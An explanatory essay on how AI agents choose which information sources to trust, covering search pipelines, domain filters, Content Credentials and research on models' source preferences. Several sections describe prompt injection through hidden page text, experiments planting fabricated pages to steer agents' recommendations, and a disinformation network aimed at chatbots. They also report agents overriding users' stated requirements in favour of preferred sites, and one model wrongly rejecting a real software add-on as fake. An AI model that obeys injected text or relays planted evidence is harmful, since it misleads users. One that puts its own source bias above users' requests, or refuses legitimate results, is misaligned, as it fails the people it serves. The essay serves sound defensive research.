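# Who should decide which information sources AI agents are permitted to trust

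## How an AI agent comes to rely on a source

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, such as searching the web, reading pages and acting on what it finds. A source is the outlet, agency, journal, website or person that a piece of information comes from. Agents go through far more material than their users look at, so someone has to decide which sources an agent may rely on. Several parties currently make that decision, without much coordination.

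Certification is one way to bring order to how agents come to rely on sources. A third party states in machine-readable form that a source meets a given standard, and can later withdraw that statement. The worry is that certifiers would become epistemic gatekeepers, controlling which information and sources reach people. People already rely on the testimony of scientists, journalists and other experts because nobody has time to master every subject, as Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google point out in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026). When they use an agent, somebody else also chooses whose testimony they hear.

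### How many people get information this way

*AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) describes a nine-country survey in which 38% of respondents had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025 and 11% in 2024. In the six countries with figures for earlier years, 20% had turned to it for advice and 9% for news. Many more people encounter AI answers without asking for them, since 57% had seen or used one in a search engine that week. Only 14% had used an agent in the full sense for a real task.

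American figures look similar. About 15% of US adults get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier, and 65% never do, according to *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026). *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, reports no growth in the United States. The two results can both be right, because the Institute counts weekly use and published in June, while Haner's data come from August and include anyone who gets news this way at least sometimes. More US adults use chatbots for health information than for news, and 32% asked one about health in the past year, according to KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026).

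Simon reports that three quarters of the people who used AI for factual questions trusted the answers, but only 21% gave reliability as a reason for using it. The main reason, given by 64%, was that using AI is faster and easier.

### One question, step by step

Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, has a headache and asks an agent whether ibuprofen is safe to take with it.

The agent may not look anything up. Anthropic's model Claude searches when a question depends on recent or changing information and answers directly when it is about "established facts", according to Anthropic's *Web search tool*. Doctors have known about this interaction for decades, so an answer could well come from training data, the text from which the model learned. The model developer chose that text, though publishers have a partial say because they can block the crawler that gathers it (OpenAI's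 is GPTBot). The business that deploys the agent can push the model to search more often through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question. But if the model doesn't search, a list of approved websites has no effect on the answer.

Now suppose the second medicine reached the market last spring, and the agent does search. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* says little more than that ChatGPT typically rewrites the question into one or more targeted queries when it uses outside search providers, and ranks the results by "multiple factors". Here the model developer and the search company choose the sources. Search Engine Land's *Inside ChatGPT’s retrieval stack* gives more detail. In it, the co-founder of a digital-marketing consultancy analyses the data that ChatGPT sent to browsers in July and August 2026. About 75% of results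 came from OpenAI's own index on a free account with the "Think" option on, while about 75% came from Google's results in the paid "Thinking" mode. Two people who ask the same question about the two drugs can therefore get answers based on different collections of pages, neither of which they chose. The exact shares shift within weeks and should be read with some caution, because OpenAI does not document these pipelines and the consultancy had to infer some of them.

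The model's training also influences where it searches. Search Engine Land found that, at the highest effort setting, 58% of ChatGPT's queries in mid-August named a particular website to search within. In those cases, the model selected the site before any search engine ranked any results.

According to OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers*, a publisher can keep its text out of ChatGPT's summaries by blocking OAI-SearchBot, the company's search crawler, but its link and title may still appear in OpenAI's Atlas browser unless it adds a further tag. Other publishers supply content directly. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* named the Associated Press, Reuters and Le Monde among the company's partners when the feature launched in 2024. If a medical journal blocks the crawler and a supplement shop allows it, the agent can use the shop's text but not the journal's.

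Governments could also influence how sources are ranked. A British proposal would give established media brands more prominence on YouTube and TikTok, as Pew Research Center notes in *New AI chatbot compiles news only from sources rated as reliable*. A government could write the same kind of rule for the index an agent searches.

Next, the business that builds the agent can set domain filters: an allowlist of the only sources the agent may use, or a blocklist of sources it may not use. OpenAI's *Web search* limits either list to 100 domains and gives a medical example with five permitted sites: PubMed, ClinicalTrials.gov, the World Health Organization, and the US agencies CDC and FDA. The blocked sites are Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. Four of the five permitted sites belong to the US government, which therefore influences the agent as a publisher, without having ordered anyone to do anything.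 If those agencies changed their advice, an agent with this list would follow them.

The example also shows the two errors possible with any list. One is wrongful exclusion of a sound source, as when this allowlist shuts out the European Medicines Agency. The other is wrongful admission of an unsound one. PubMed indexes millions of papers from thousands of journals, some of them poor, and a filter that works on domain names admits them all. Anthropic's *Server tools* describes somewhat finer control for searches, where an entry can cover a single section of a website, but when Claude opens a page directly, the filter checks only the domain. Filters can also fail to block the domains they list. The bug report *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases* describes 213 tests of OpenAI's tool, 13 of which returned blocked domains among the sources.

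The business can also give the model instructions in plain words. In one of its sample prompts, OpenAI asks the model to prioritise "reliable, up-to-date sources", such as peer-reviewed research and health organisations. Users can also ask for a particular source. Such instructions are less rigid than a hard filter because the model has to judge what counts as reliable.

The pages then disagree. A regulator's label warns against the combination, but someone on a forum reports taking both for three years without trouble. Unless someone has set a rule for such conflicts, the judgment is left to the model, and so to the developer who trained it (a later section covers experiments on how models do this). Some users deliberately leave this judgment to the model. In Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a third of people who use chatbots for news said they ask them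 to assess how reliable a news source is, which makes the model a kind of informal certifier.

The model often sees less than a full page of a source. In 93% of the answers that Search Engine Land captured from ChatGPT's fast mode in July, the system opened no pages and worked only from titles and snippets of about 200 characters. It would have missed a warning in the ninth paragraph of a drug label. The fast mode changed considerably in August, so that figure may be out of date. Claude can also write code that filters search results before the model reads them.

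### The citation, and who opens it

The answer cites only some of the pages that the model consulted. OpenAI makes a complete list of those pages available to the developer, and it is often longer than the list of citations. In the July data from Search Engine Land, ChatGPT retrieved pages from arXiv, a store of scientific preprints, more than 2,600 times and cited them 10 times. Some links in its answers matched no search result, and the consultancy suspects that the model produced them from memory. Users can check a claim through its citation, but citations are a poor guide to everything that shaped the answer.

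OpenAI advises users to open a cited source and see whether it supports the answer. According to the Reuters Institute, 4% of all respondents in 27 markets say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, against 19% from search engines. The chatbot figure is low partly because only 9% of people in those markets use chatbots for news. GIJN's *‘Unsettled Time’* (2026) reports from the same year's survey that the share among chatbot users is 42%. People who click through from chatbots are more likely than search users to say they do it to verify something.

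These are self-reports, and people tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are. Browsing records give lower numbers, though they cover AI summaries in Google search, not chatbots. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used data from 900 US adults who agreed to share their browsing. According to 9to5Google, users clicked a result 8% of the time when an AI summary appeared and 15% when none did, and they clicked a link inside the summary 1% of the time. This comparison can't show that the summaries caused the difference, because Google may show them mostly for questions that a short answer settles. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) addressed this problem with a randomised experiment on 1,065 users. Summaries cut clicks to ordinary results by 39.8%, according to PPC Land's *Researchers find Google AI Overviews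 cut publisher clicks 39.8%*.

For a large share of questions, nobody checks the sources behind the answer, so whoever chose those sources has made the final decision about which ones the reader relies on.

### Opening, believing and acting

After answering, an agent may also act, for example by ordering the ibuprofen or messaging a pharmacy to change a repeat prescription. The user has more say at this step than at any earlier one. OpenAI says that when ChatGPT helps book a restaurant, it may ask permission before sharing the user's name and email address, and the user confirms the booking. But the user is approving the action, and isn't asked about the web page that led the agent to suggest the restaurant.

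"Permitted to trust" can therefore mean that an agent may open a page, believe and cite it, or act on it. A source can merit one of these permissions without the others. An agent looking into the two medicines might reasonably open the patient forum to learn what side effects people report. It should not cite the forum as proof that the combination is safe, and it certainly should not change a prescription because of it. Domain filters control which pages an agent can open. What it believes depends on its training and the business's instructions, and confirmation prompts cover some of its actions. A certificate that marked a source only as "approved" would not specify which permission it granted, and the harm from a mistake is very different in each case.

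An agent also has to keep information separate from instructions. A page can contain text addressed to the agent, such as an order to ignore other results and recommend one online pharmacy. This attack is called prompt injection, and it can use text that people don't see. Search Engine Land found that ChatGPT's page reader extracts words that a site's styling hides from human visitors. Trusting a page means treating its information as evidence about the world, and even an excellent source has no claim to direct the agent. The FDA's label is strong evidence about a drug, but an agent that finds a command on the FDA's website should still not carry it out, since an attacker may have put it there. Certifying a source's accuracy therefore doesn't protect against prompt injection. Tinfoil, a company that offers AI models with web search, has an optional safeguard in which a second model scans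 fetched pages and filters out such attempts before the main model sees them.

### Three ways to settle the choice

Together, these choices form a trust policy, the rules by which an agent admits, weighs or refuses sources. That policy is currently split among half a dozen parties, and most users have never seen it. There are three main proposals for who should write it.

A central registry is a maintained list of certified or approved sources that agents can consult, controlled by one or a few bodies. NewsGuard, a company that rates news outlets, already runs something close to this on a small scale. Its chatbot uses only sources that NewsGuard has rated reliable, according to Pew Research Center.

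In a decentralised reputation system, software computes a score for each source from the judgments or behaviour of many parties, and agents give more weight to sources that score well. Nobody has to keep a list of trusted sources.

Under a user-set policy, the person the agent works for decides which sources it can trust. They might accept only a national health service on medicines but almost anyone on restaurants. Someone else has to write the default settings for users who never change them.

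## What a certificate can vouch for

Registries, reputation scores and users' own rules all depend on someone making statements about sources. A certifier that calls a source "approved" could have established any of five things about it.

| Assurance | What the certifier asserts | Evidence that settles it | Who can check it | How fast it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The source is who it says it is | Control of a domain name or signing key, sometimes a company registration | Any program with a list of trusted issuers | When the domain or key changes hands |
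| Origin | Nobody has altered the file since signing, and its history is on record | A digital signature that matches the file | Any program with the file and a list of trusted signers | Hardly at all, if it carries a trusted time-stamp |
| Method | The source follows a stated editorial process | Published policies, correction logs, interviews with staff | An auditor with access to the organisation | Within a year or so, or overnight under a new owner |
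| Track record | Most of the source's past claims were true | A sample of those claims, each checked separately | Anyone with the time and expertise | Slowly, until the source itself changes |
| Claim | This particular claim is true | Evidence about the matter itself | Somebody who knows the subject | Anywhere from minutes to never |

A program can settle identity and origin in moments. On the web, identity rests on the domain name, which *Measuring Identity Confusion with Uniform Resource Locators* (Reynolds, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes as the only identity evidence that a fraudster can't fake. The paper also reports that people fall for addresses that disguise the real domain. An agent should do better because it can compare addresses character by character, but only if it knows which domain is the right one.

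Method takes more work to check, since a newsroom can publish a corrections policy and then ignore it. The Journalism Trust Initiative, which certifies news publishers, mainly assesses method, while NewsGuard's ratings combine method with track record. A track record depends on which past claims someone picks to check, so a newspaper that prints a lot of football scores will look very accurate. A good record can also be built to deceive. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, points out that some financial fraudsters build a reputation for honesty until they are ready to exploit it.

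The person asking about warfarin cares only about the last row of the table. If agents could reliably check every claim, they would hardly need certificates. In 2024, Schlichtkrull put the best automated fact-checking systems at 60–65% correct on real-world claims. Models have become much stronger since, but some claims are hard for any model to check because too little evidence has been published. After an earthquake, for example, people want to donate before anyone has published solid evidence about which appeals are genuine.

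### How Content Credentials work

The main example of an origin assurance is the Content Credential, a signed record of a file's history. The standard comes from an industry body, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and covers images, video, audio and documents. C2PA (2025) describes a record with three parts: a set of statements about the file, a structure that ties them to the signer, and a digital signature over the whole.

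When someone takes a photograph with a camera that supports the standard, the camera records statements about the picture, such as which device took it. The record must list what the signer did to the file, for example "created" or "edited", and include a hash, a short string computed from the file that changes if the file is altered in any way. The camera then signs the record with a private key. Later, a viewer's software recomputes the hash, verifies the signature, and checks whether the signer's certificate traces back to an issuer on C2PA's trust list. C2PA decides who is on that list through a programme in which issuers sign a legal agreement and submit evidence that they meet its requirements.

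The private key belongs to the camera or editing software, and the core standard leaves out people's identities, partly for privacy. A file can therefore have a well-documented origin without showing who took the picture. A photographer or newsroom that wants to be named can add another signature, which the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* treats as independent of the tool's.

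The signature also does not show that the content is true. In its explainer, C2PA writes that "provenance information alone cannot tell you whether the digital content is true". The technical standard, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, covers trust in the signer's identity and leaves viewers to decide whether the signer's statements are true. A genuine photograph of a flood can still mislead if its caption names the wrong city. Conversely, Marchal and colleagues note that many AI-edited images are not misleading, such as one with its background removed.

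The history may have gaps too. Anyone can strip the record from a file. If someone crops a picture in software that doesn't support the standard, the record won't include the crop, and the next signer implicitly vouches for the crop. C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without credentials. It says it doesn't intend to create a two-tier system, but an agent that refused all unsigned files would create one.

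A more basic obstacle is that agents need the file to check a hash. When ChatGPT's fast mode worked only from search snippets, it had no file to check a signature against.

Without a trusted time-stamp, a credential stops being valid when the signing certificate expires, even though the photograph hasn't changed. The signer can add a time-stamp later, but only before the certificate expires.

A certificate can be wrong about where an image came from. Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6 III camera in late August 2025 and confirmed a flaw in the feature within about a week. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the photographer Adam Horshack used the camera's multiple-exposure mode to get a valid signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates, but the available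 validation tools did not check for revocation by default, so they continued to accept the picture. When Horshack forced the check, his images correctly failed validation.

The standard makes it optional to check online whether a certificate has been withdrawn, because asking the issuer can reveal which file someone is looking at. That privacy concern is reasonable, but making the check optional means an agent's developer has to decide whether a withdrawn certificate counts.

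### Why identity passes for reliability

People have misread certificates for decades. Browsers used to show a padlock when a site had an encrypted connection and a certificate, in which a company vouches that the site's encryption key belongs to its domain name. The padlock didn't indicate whether the domain's owner was honest.

In *It builds trust with the customers*, the Google researchers von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark showed 1,880 American Chrome users a mock-up of an unfamiliar online shop. Only 11% understood the padlock to mean a secure connection and nothing else. Another 59% expected a secure connection plus other protections, and 30% expected only other protections. With the padlock on screen, 74% said they would probably go ahead with an order, and 50% said so without it. Among people who mentioned the padlock, 88% of those who misunderstood it found the shop trustworthy, compared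 with 75% of those who understood it. The survey asked people to judge the shop's security, which probably made them look at the icon more than they would at home. But the finding that most people misunderstand the padlock seems solid. In another survey, reported by RTÉ, 7% of 463 respondents gave the correct meaning.

Certificate authorities, the companies that issue these certificates, also sold a stronger kind, the extended-validation certificate. To issue one, they spend days or weeks tying the domain to a legal entity, and browsers displayed that entity's name next to the address. These certificates still vouch only for identity. According to *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019), they were never meant to verify that the holder is law-abiding, trustworthy or safe. Even the identity can confuse people. The budgeting site mint.com appeared as "Intuit Inc.",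 and two companies in different countries can register the same name.

Thompson and colleagues hid the company name from 1% of Chrome users and compared them with another 1% who could see it. Both groups left pages, submitted forms and filled in card details at about the same rates. In a separate survey, the researchers showed Americans a PayPal login page that made it look as if the company was registered in Mexico, Russia or Brazil. At most 8% of any group mentioned the odd country code, and people felt about as comfortable logging in as they did with the correct one.

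People read too much into the padlock and mostly ignored the company name. An agent can read every field of a certificate, so it is less likely to overlook the name, but it could easily read too much into the certificate. Finding out whether a source is reliable is slow and expensive, while an agent can process a valid identity certificate at once. Treating the certificate as a sign of reliability may work for a while, if reputable organisations are the first to get certified. Once certification brings traffic, dishonest sites will want it too. iTnews Asia's *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status* reports that most phishing sites now show the lock. The FBI warned people in 2019 not to trust a site because of it, and Google replaced the padlock in Chrome with a neutral settings icon.

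Some experimental evidence suggests that models rely heavily on what they learn about a source. Schlichtkrull asked 19 models, acting as research agents, to decide whether to relay 60 misleading documents to a user. On average they relayed 89%. The figure fell to 39% when the prompt included a sentence refuting the document, and to 15% when it instead included a critical background check on the source. The background check worked better in all 19 models. The experiment tested only warnings, not whether a favourable certificate raises trust by as much. If it does, a certificate that only proves identity could lead models to relay many false claims.

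### Hard cases

A state broadcaster that misleads its audience can pass every identity check, and its cameras can sign genuine footage. It may well have a published editorial code. Its track record might also look decent if the checker counts false sentences, because a broadcaster can mislead by leaving things out. Schlichtkrull notes that deployed systems have already repeated state-media propaganda. Blocking the broadcaster entirely would still be a mistake, because it is an excellent source when someone asks what that government's position is, and the identity certificate is what the agent needs to answer that question.

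A certifier may have audited how a newspaper's reporters confirm facts, but a columnist's forecast of an economic collapse, published under the same domain name, never went through that process. An agent that cites the column as the newspaper's finding wrongly treats it as covered by the certificate. To prevent this, the certificate would have to apply to sections or individual articles, a finer level than most domain filters now use.

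The anonymous specialist has the opposite problem. Suppose an engineer posts, under a made-up name, a correct explanation of why a bridge is unsafe. She has no legal identity on record and no editor, so an allowlist would exclude her. But another engineer can check her argument, and she can build a track record without giving her name by signing everything with the same key. C2PA's standard allows something similar by permitting validation software to let users keep a private "address book" of signers they have decided to trust. Some people have good reason to stay anonymous. In one of C2PA's examples, a witness films police violence, and a human rights organisation removes the witness's identity before passing the footage on.

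A retracted paper can pass nearly every check even though its claim is unsound. In 1998, *The Lancet* published Andrew Wakefield's paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism, and it retracted the paper in 2010. A signature on the original file would still match, since the file hasn't changed, and the journal would still be the real *Lancet*, with a strong record overall. So the agent has to look up the paper's current status when it reads it. Certifiers should also be careful about counting retractions against a journal, because a journal that never retracts anything may not be looking for errors.

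The hardest case is an official agency whose new leadership rewrites its guidance for political reasons, against the advice of its own scientists. The domain and signing keys stay the same, and perhaps nobody outside the agency knows yet that its method has changed. Its track record also barely changes. If 980 of its last 1,000 checked statements were true and it then publishes 20 false ones, its score drops from 98% to 96%. Agents that rely on what a program can easily check will therefore keep trusting the new page. An agent might catch the problem by comparing the guidance with earlier versions and with guidance from agencies in other countries. A certifier could also suspend an agency's certificate when its leadership changes, until a new audit is done. But somebody then has to decide whether the new guidance reflects politics or new evidence, and a certifier that gets this wrong, or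 has political biases of its own, will do real damage.

### Reliability depends on the subject

Marchal and colleagues describe a trustworthy source as competent within a particular domain, as well as honest. A single score for an outlet hides how its competence varies by domain. Suppose 90% of one outlet's claims are about sport, where it is right 98% of the time, and 10% are about medicine, where it is right 60% of the time. Its overall score is 94%. A rival that is right 92% of the time in both subjects scores lower overall but is far more reliable on medicine. An agent given only the overall scores would choose the first outlet even for a question about warfarin.

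Scoring each subject separately fixes this but needs much more data. With 1,000 checked claims and an accuracy of 90%, the margin of error is about two percentage points. If the certifier spreads those claims evenly over 20 subjects, each has only 50, and the margin grows to about eight points. Small specialist publications would suffer most, since they may not have published 50 checkable claims on any subject. Certifiers would also have to define the boundaries between subjects, for instance whether a report on drug prices counts as medicine or economics.

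## How AI agents judge sources without a binding list

An agent with no certificates to consult and no domain filter still has to decide which page to believe when two disagree, and which pages to cite. Certification is only worth having if it improves on what agents already do. Researchers have measured this in three ways: with invented sources in the laboratory, by counting what deployed assistants cite, and by planting false pages in search results. (A later section covers an Icelandic comparison of curated and open search.)

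### Government first, then newspapers, then people

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested whether a model's answer changes with the source of the information. Models' training data includes a great deal about real outlets, which would have made the results harder to interpret, so the researchers used invented facts and sources. They took 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other entities from an existing dataset and made pairs of tables that differed in one detail, such as a person's date of birth, producing 7,440 conflicts in which both versions were about equally plausible. They then attributed the tables to made-up government agencies, newspapers, social media accounts or private individuals.

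For each pair, they first showed the model the two tables without sources and recorded the probability it gave to answer A, counting only answers A and B. Then they added the sources and measured again:

source preference = P(A, with sources) − P(A, without sources)

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 50% at first, and 70% once table A comes from a government agency and table B from a private person. Its preference for the agency on that pair is 20 percentage points. The researchers averaged this preference over all pairs and showed each pair in both orders, because the position of an option also influences models.

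Researchers tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from four families. All 13 preferred a table with a source to one without. When both tables had sources, 11 of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution (governments and newspapers) above both kinds of individual (private people and social media accounts). The combined ranking put government first and newspapers second. Models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. The tables gave no way to tell which version was right, but most models still usually chose one when the researchers added the option "Can't be answered".

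This ranking is easy to overturn by repeating a claim. In one test, a government agency contradicted a social media account whose table appeared twice. All 13 models switched to the social media version, shifting by about 30 points on average, although the second copy added no evidence. When the two copies came from different accounts, the shift was about 34 points. But when the researchers printed the table once and named both accounts above it, the shift was only about 6 points, and the models stayed with the government. The repeated text therefore affected the models much more than the number of sources did.

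Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but in most cases it didn't restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a copy of one small model, Gemma-3-4B, to answer as the original did without repetition, even when a table appeared twice. They combined this with a prompt about credibility. The largest reduction in the effect of repetition was 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55, when the model compared a government source with no source. In that comparison, it kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government. The researchers don't know whether the method would work in realistic searches.

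### Newer models

The 13 models date from 2024 and early 2025 and had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested a partly newer set of 13 models, including GPT-5, in nearly 670,000 trials. They asked a question with a numerical answer, told the model that a named news site gave a particular figure, and measured how far the model's answer moved. They used 132 real sites, with reliability scores that combined the judgments of several rating organisations.

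The models barely distinguished between reliable and unreliable sites. They shifted their answers more for the more reliable of two sites in 51–52% of comparisons, when chance would give 50%. A site's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability, though both effects were small. Larger and newer models were better at recognising when a claim would bring them closer to the truth, but no better at weighing sources.

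This seems to contradict the clear ranking in the first study, but the two experiments differ. The models in *Whose Facts Win?* had no prior information about the facts and had to choose between different kinds of source. In this experiment, the models already had their own answer, and every source was a news site. Together, the results suggest that models respond to the kind of source and how well known it is, and hardly at all to how reliable the particular outlet is.

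Models can judge reliability to some extent. When Ashkinaze and colleagues made them rate each site before answering, the ratings correlated moderately with the expert scores (0.41), and the models then partly followed their own ratings. A developer could add that instruction to a system prompt today. Sites of medium credibility may be harder to judge. *The Synthetic Web* (2026), which tests agents on a simulated internet, left them out because models in pilot runs struggled to tell them from good and bad ones. A certificate would probably help most for these sites.

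In the most recent study, *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) gave 4,822 shopping, hotel and literature search requests to agents built on 12 models, some as recent as GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.7-Flash, and let them search the live web. The researchers compared results from different websites that met the same requirements, and rotated their order so that position couldn't explain the agents' choices. Every model favoured some sites and avoided others, and the models largely agreed on which. For example, ten of the 12 favoured Booking.com and half avoided Expedia.

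These preferences can outweigh the user's request. The researchers looked at pairs in which one result met one requirement fewer than the other and the agent picked only one of them. When the worse result came from a favoured site and the better one from an avoided site, agents typically picked the worse one 68% of the time. With the sites swapped, they picked the worse one 2% of the time. The name alone has an effect. GPT-5.6-Luna chose the same product 27 percentage points more often under a favoured shop's name than under an avoided one's.

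Choosing a hotel is different from judging whether a claim is true, and a shopper may prefer a shop for good reasons that no list of requirements captures, such as easy returns. But newer models in the Qwen and Llama families had stronger preferences than older ones, so the problem doesn't seem to be going away by itself. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) found that source preferences sometimes completely override the content, and that simple prompts often fail to change this.

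### What deployed assistants cite

On 11 January 2026, Jacques, Datuowei and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.2 Pro 100 common health questions, requested sources each time, and classified the 615 sources it cited (*Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources*, 2026). Established institutions supplied 75.7% of them, a category that included hospitals, government bodies, professional associations, journals, news media and Wikipedia. Ten organisations accounted for 52.8% of the citations, led by Wikipedia (10.7%), the Mayo Clinic (9.9%) and the Cleveland Clinic (9.8%).

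That is fairly reassuring for someone asking about warfarin, although it covers only one model on one day. But the institutions often lacked the signs of quality that a certifier might look for. Only 13.4% of the government pages stated that a medical professional had reviewed them, compared with 71.1% of pages from commercial health platforms. A certifier that relied on such statements would rank commercial platforms above government agencies.

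News citations can be even more concentrated. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed 366,087 citations from 12 models between March and May 2025, 9% of which went to news outlets. The top 20 outlets received 67.3% of OpenAI's news citations, 31.9% of Google's and 28.5% of Perplexity's. Reuters received 22.8% of OpenAI's and the Associated Press 12.2%. OpenAI had named both as partners, which may have increased their shares, though Le Monde was also a partner and received 0.8%.

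High-quality outlets made up between 89.7% and 96.2% of news citations, depending on the company. Right-leaning outlets, classified by which party's registered voters shared them on Twitter, made up at most 1.2%. Yang can't say whether this comes from the training data, the search index or something else. Users don't seem to push companies towards better sources. In 1,534 head-to-head comparisons, people preferred longer answers but showed no detectable preference for answers that cited higher-quality outlets, or for either political side.

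The sources a user gets also depend on which assistant they use and what language they ask in. Over two weeks in February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues asked six chatbots 2,100 questions based on same-day BBC reporting (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). Grok 4 cited the BBC 28.5% of the time, GPT-5 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never. The BBC tells AI crawlers not to access its site and has threatened legal action, so a company that complies will cite it less, and the researchers think this explains much of the gap. For questions in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi-language outlet, and their accuracy was 79%, compared with 89–91% in the other five languages. For example, the BBC's Hindi service reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant mariners, but models answered from English pages that put the share at 10–12%.

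Assistants also cite many obscure sites. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) counted 26,266 different sources in answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The Gini index of citations across web domains was 0.68, where 0 means every domain gets the same number and values near 1 mean a few get nearly all. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that the domains assistants cite rank higher on average than those in their search results. The paper treats this as a preference for authoritative sources, but the ranking it uses, Tranco, measures popularity, so the result fits the laboratory finding that fame counts for more than reliability.

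### When someone plants the evidence

These audits describe ordinary conditions, in which most of the top search results are honest. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested agents on results that included dishonest pages. They asked 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced one to three of the ten search results with fabricated pages promoting a particular product or service. The pages existed only inside the test system. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent recommended the promoted item.

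The attacks succeeded 13.4% of the time on average across 13 models, ranging from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Hidden commands to the agent almost never worked. Fabricated pages that looked like ordinary evidence worked much more often, and the most effective kind succeeded 37.2% of the time on average. A defensive prompt lowered the success rate for all three models the researchers tried it on, but only from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers assumed that the fabricated pages reach the top results, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens on the real web.

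Unlike the older models tested in *Whose Facts Win?*, Gemini 3 Flash was almost unaffected by repetition of one source, but it was influenced by how many apparently separate sources agreed. In one version of the test, the attack succeeded 39% of the time with one fabricated source, 55% with two and 77% with three. Counting sources is more sensible than counting copies of a text, but the agent couldn't tell whether the sources were really independent. False identities exploit the same weakness in reputation systems.

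An agent can also be too suspicious. In a small side test, the researchers asked for add-ons to OpenClaw, a real software agent. When the results contained no fabricated pages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons as fake or unsafe in 8 of 10 cases, while GPT-5.4-mini never did. When fabricated pages were included, GPT-5.4-mini recommended a non-existent add-on all ten times and Claude never did. Lists make the same two errors, wrongful exclusion and wrongful admission, and in this test each model made mostly one of them.

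Outside the laboratory, the best-known case is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network seemed designed to influence chatbots more than human readers. NewsGuard then tested ten leading chatbots and found they repeated the network's false claims in about a third of responses.

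Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less. Working from Manchester and Bern, they gave four chatbots 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives. Only 5% of responses repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). The researchers blame "data voids", topics on which credible outlets have published little, so searches return mostly poor sources.

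Riddle, a publication on Russian affairs, argues that the findings are compatible, because propaganda does best on obscure topics where it has little competition. That seems right. NewsGuard's figure describes how chatbots handle claims the network was already spreading, not the share of all answers that contain propaganda. Both tests are small and more than a year old. If data voids are the main problem, blocking the network would stop chatbots from repeating it but wouldn't give them better sources to cite.

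### Checking claims instead of sources

Schlichtkrull proposes that agents routinely check a page's content instead of relying only on who published it. The agent would first pick out the claims worth checking, because checking everything takes too many resources. It would then search for evidence, consider how much to trust the sources of that evidence, decide whether the evidence supports the claim, and explain the decision to the user. A database of published fact-checks would help a lot, since misleading claims often recur.

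In the experiment with misleading documents from the previous section, giving models both a refutation and a background check cut the share they relayed to about 5%, lower than either achieved alone. But the researcher had prepared both in advance. A deployed agent would have to find them, which is probably the harder part. Attackers can also plant false evidence where a checker looks.

Searching more doesn't necessarily help. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models as research agents and found that deeper searches made their citations less factually accurate, although the links still worked and the pages were still on topic. Models that are good at finding facts can still miss false ones. In the study by Suzgun and colleagues, the best chatbot answered 95.6% of ordinary multiple-choice news questions correctly. When the researchers added a false detail to the question, models that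 had scored 88–96% fell to 19–70%, and the worst one accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

An agent that checks claims still has to judge sources. If it finds two pages supporting a claim about a drug and three against it, it has to decide which pages to believe, so Schlichtkrull's proposal includes source criticism as a step. This step can reintroduce bias. Schlichtkrull cites research in which journalists rated claims by men as more credible than claims by women, and a checker that learns from fact-checkers' work could pick up the same bias.

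### Where the ranking comes from

A model can acquire a source preference without anyone intending it. Song and colleagues trained three small models to choose the better of two products, each labelled with an invented shop's name. One shop's name appeared on the better product in 80% of the training pairs. Afterwards, the models chose that shop 70–75% of the time even when the two products were equally good. The training rewarded only choosing the better product, but the models learned to use the shop's name as a shortcut. No preference developed when the name appeared on the better product in half of the pairs, so developers can prevent such preferences if they look for them.

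Some developers deliberately build judgments about sources into training. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes a grading rubric that fails an agent for drawing confident conclusions from "low-authority sources" when it has found no authoritative one. This is sensible, but whoever applies the rubric needs some idea of which sources have authority, which training can then pass on to the agent. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model for European languages whose developers removed the Pravda network and other domains under EU sanctions from the training data. They were unusually open about this choice and published their reasons.

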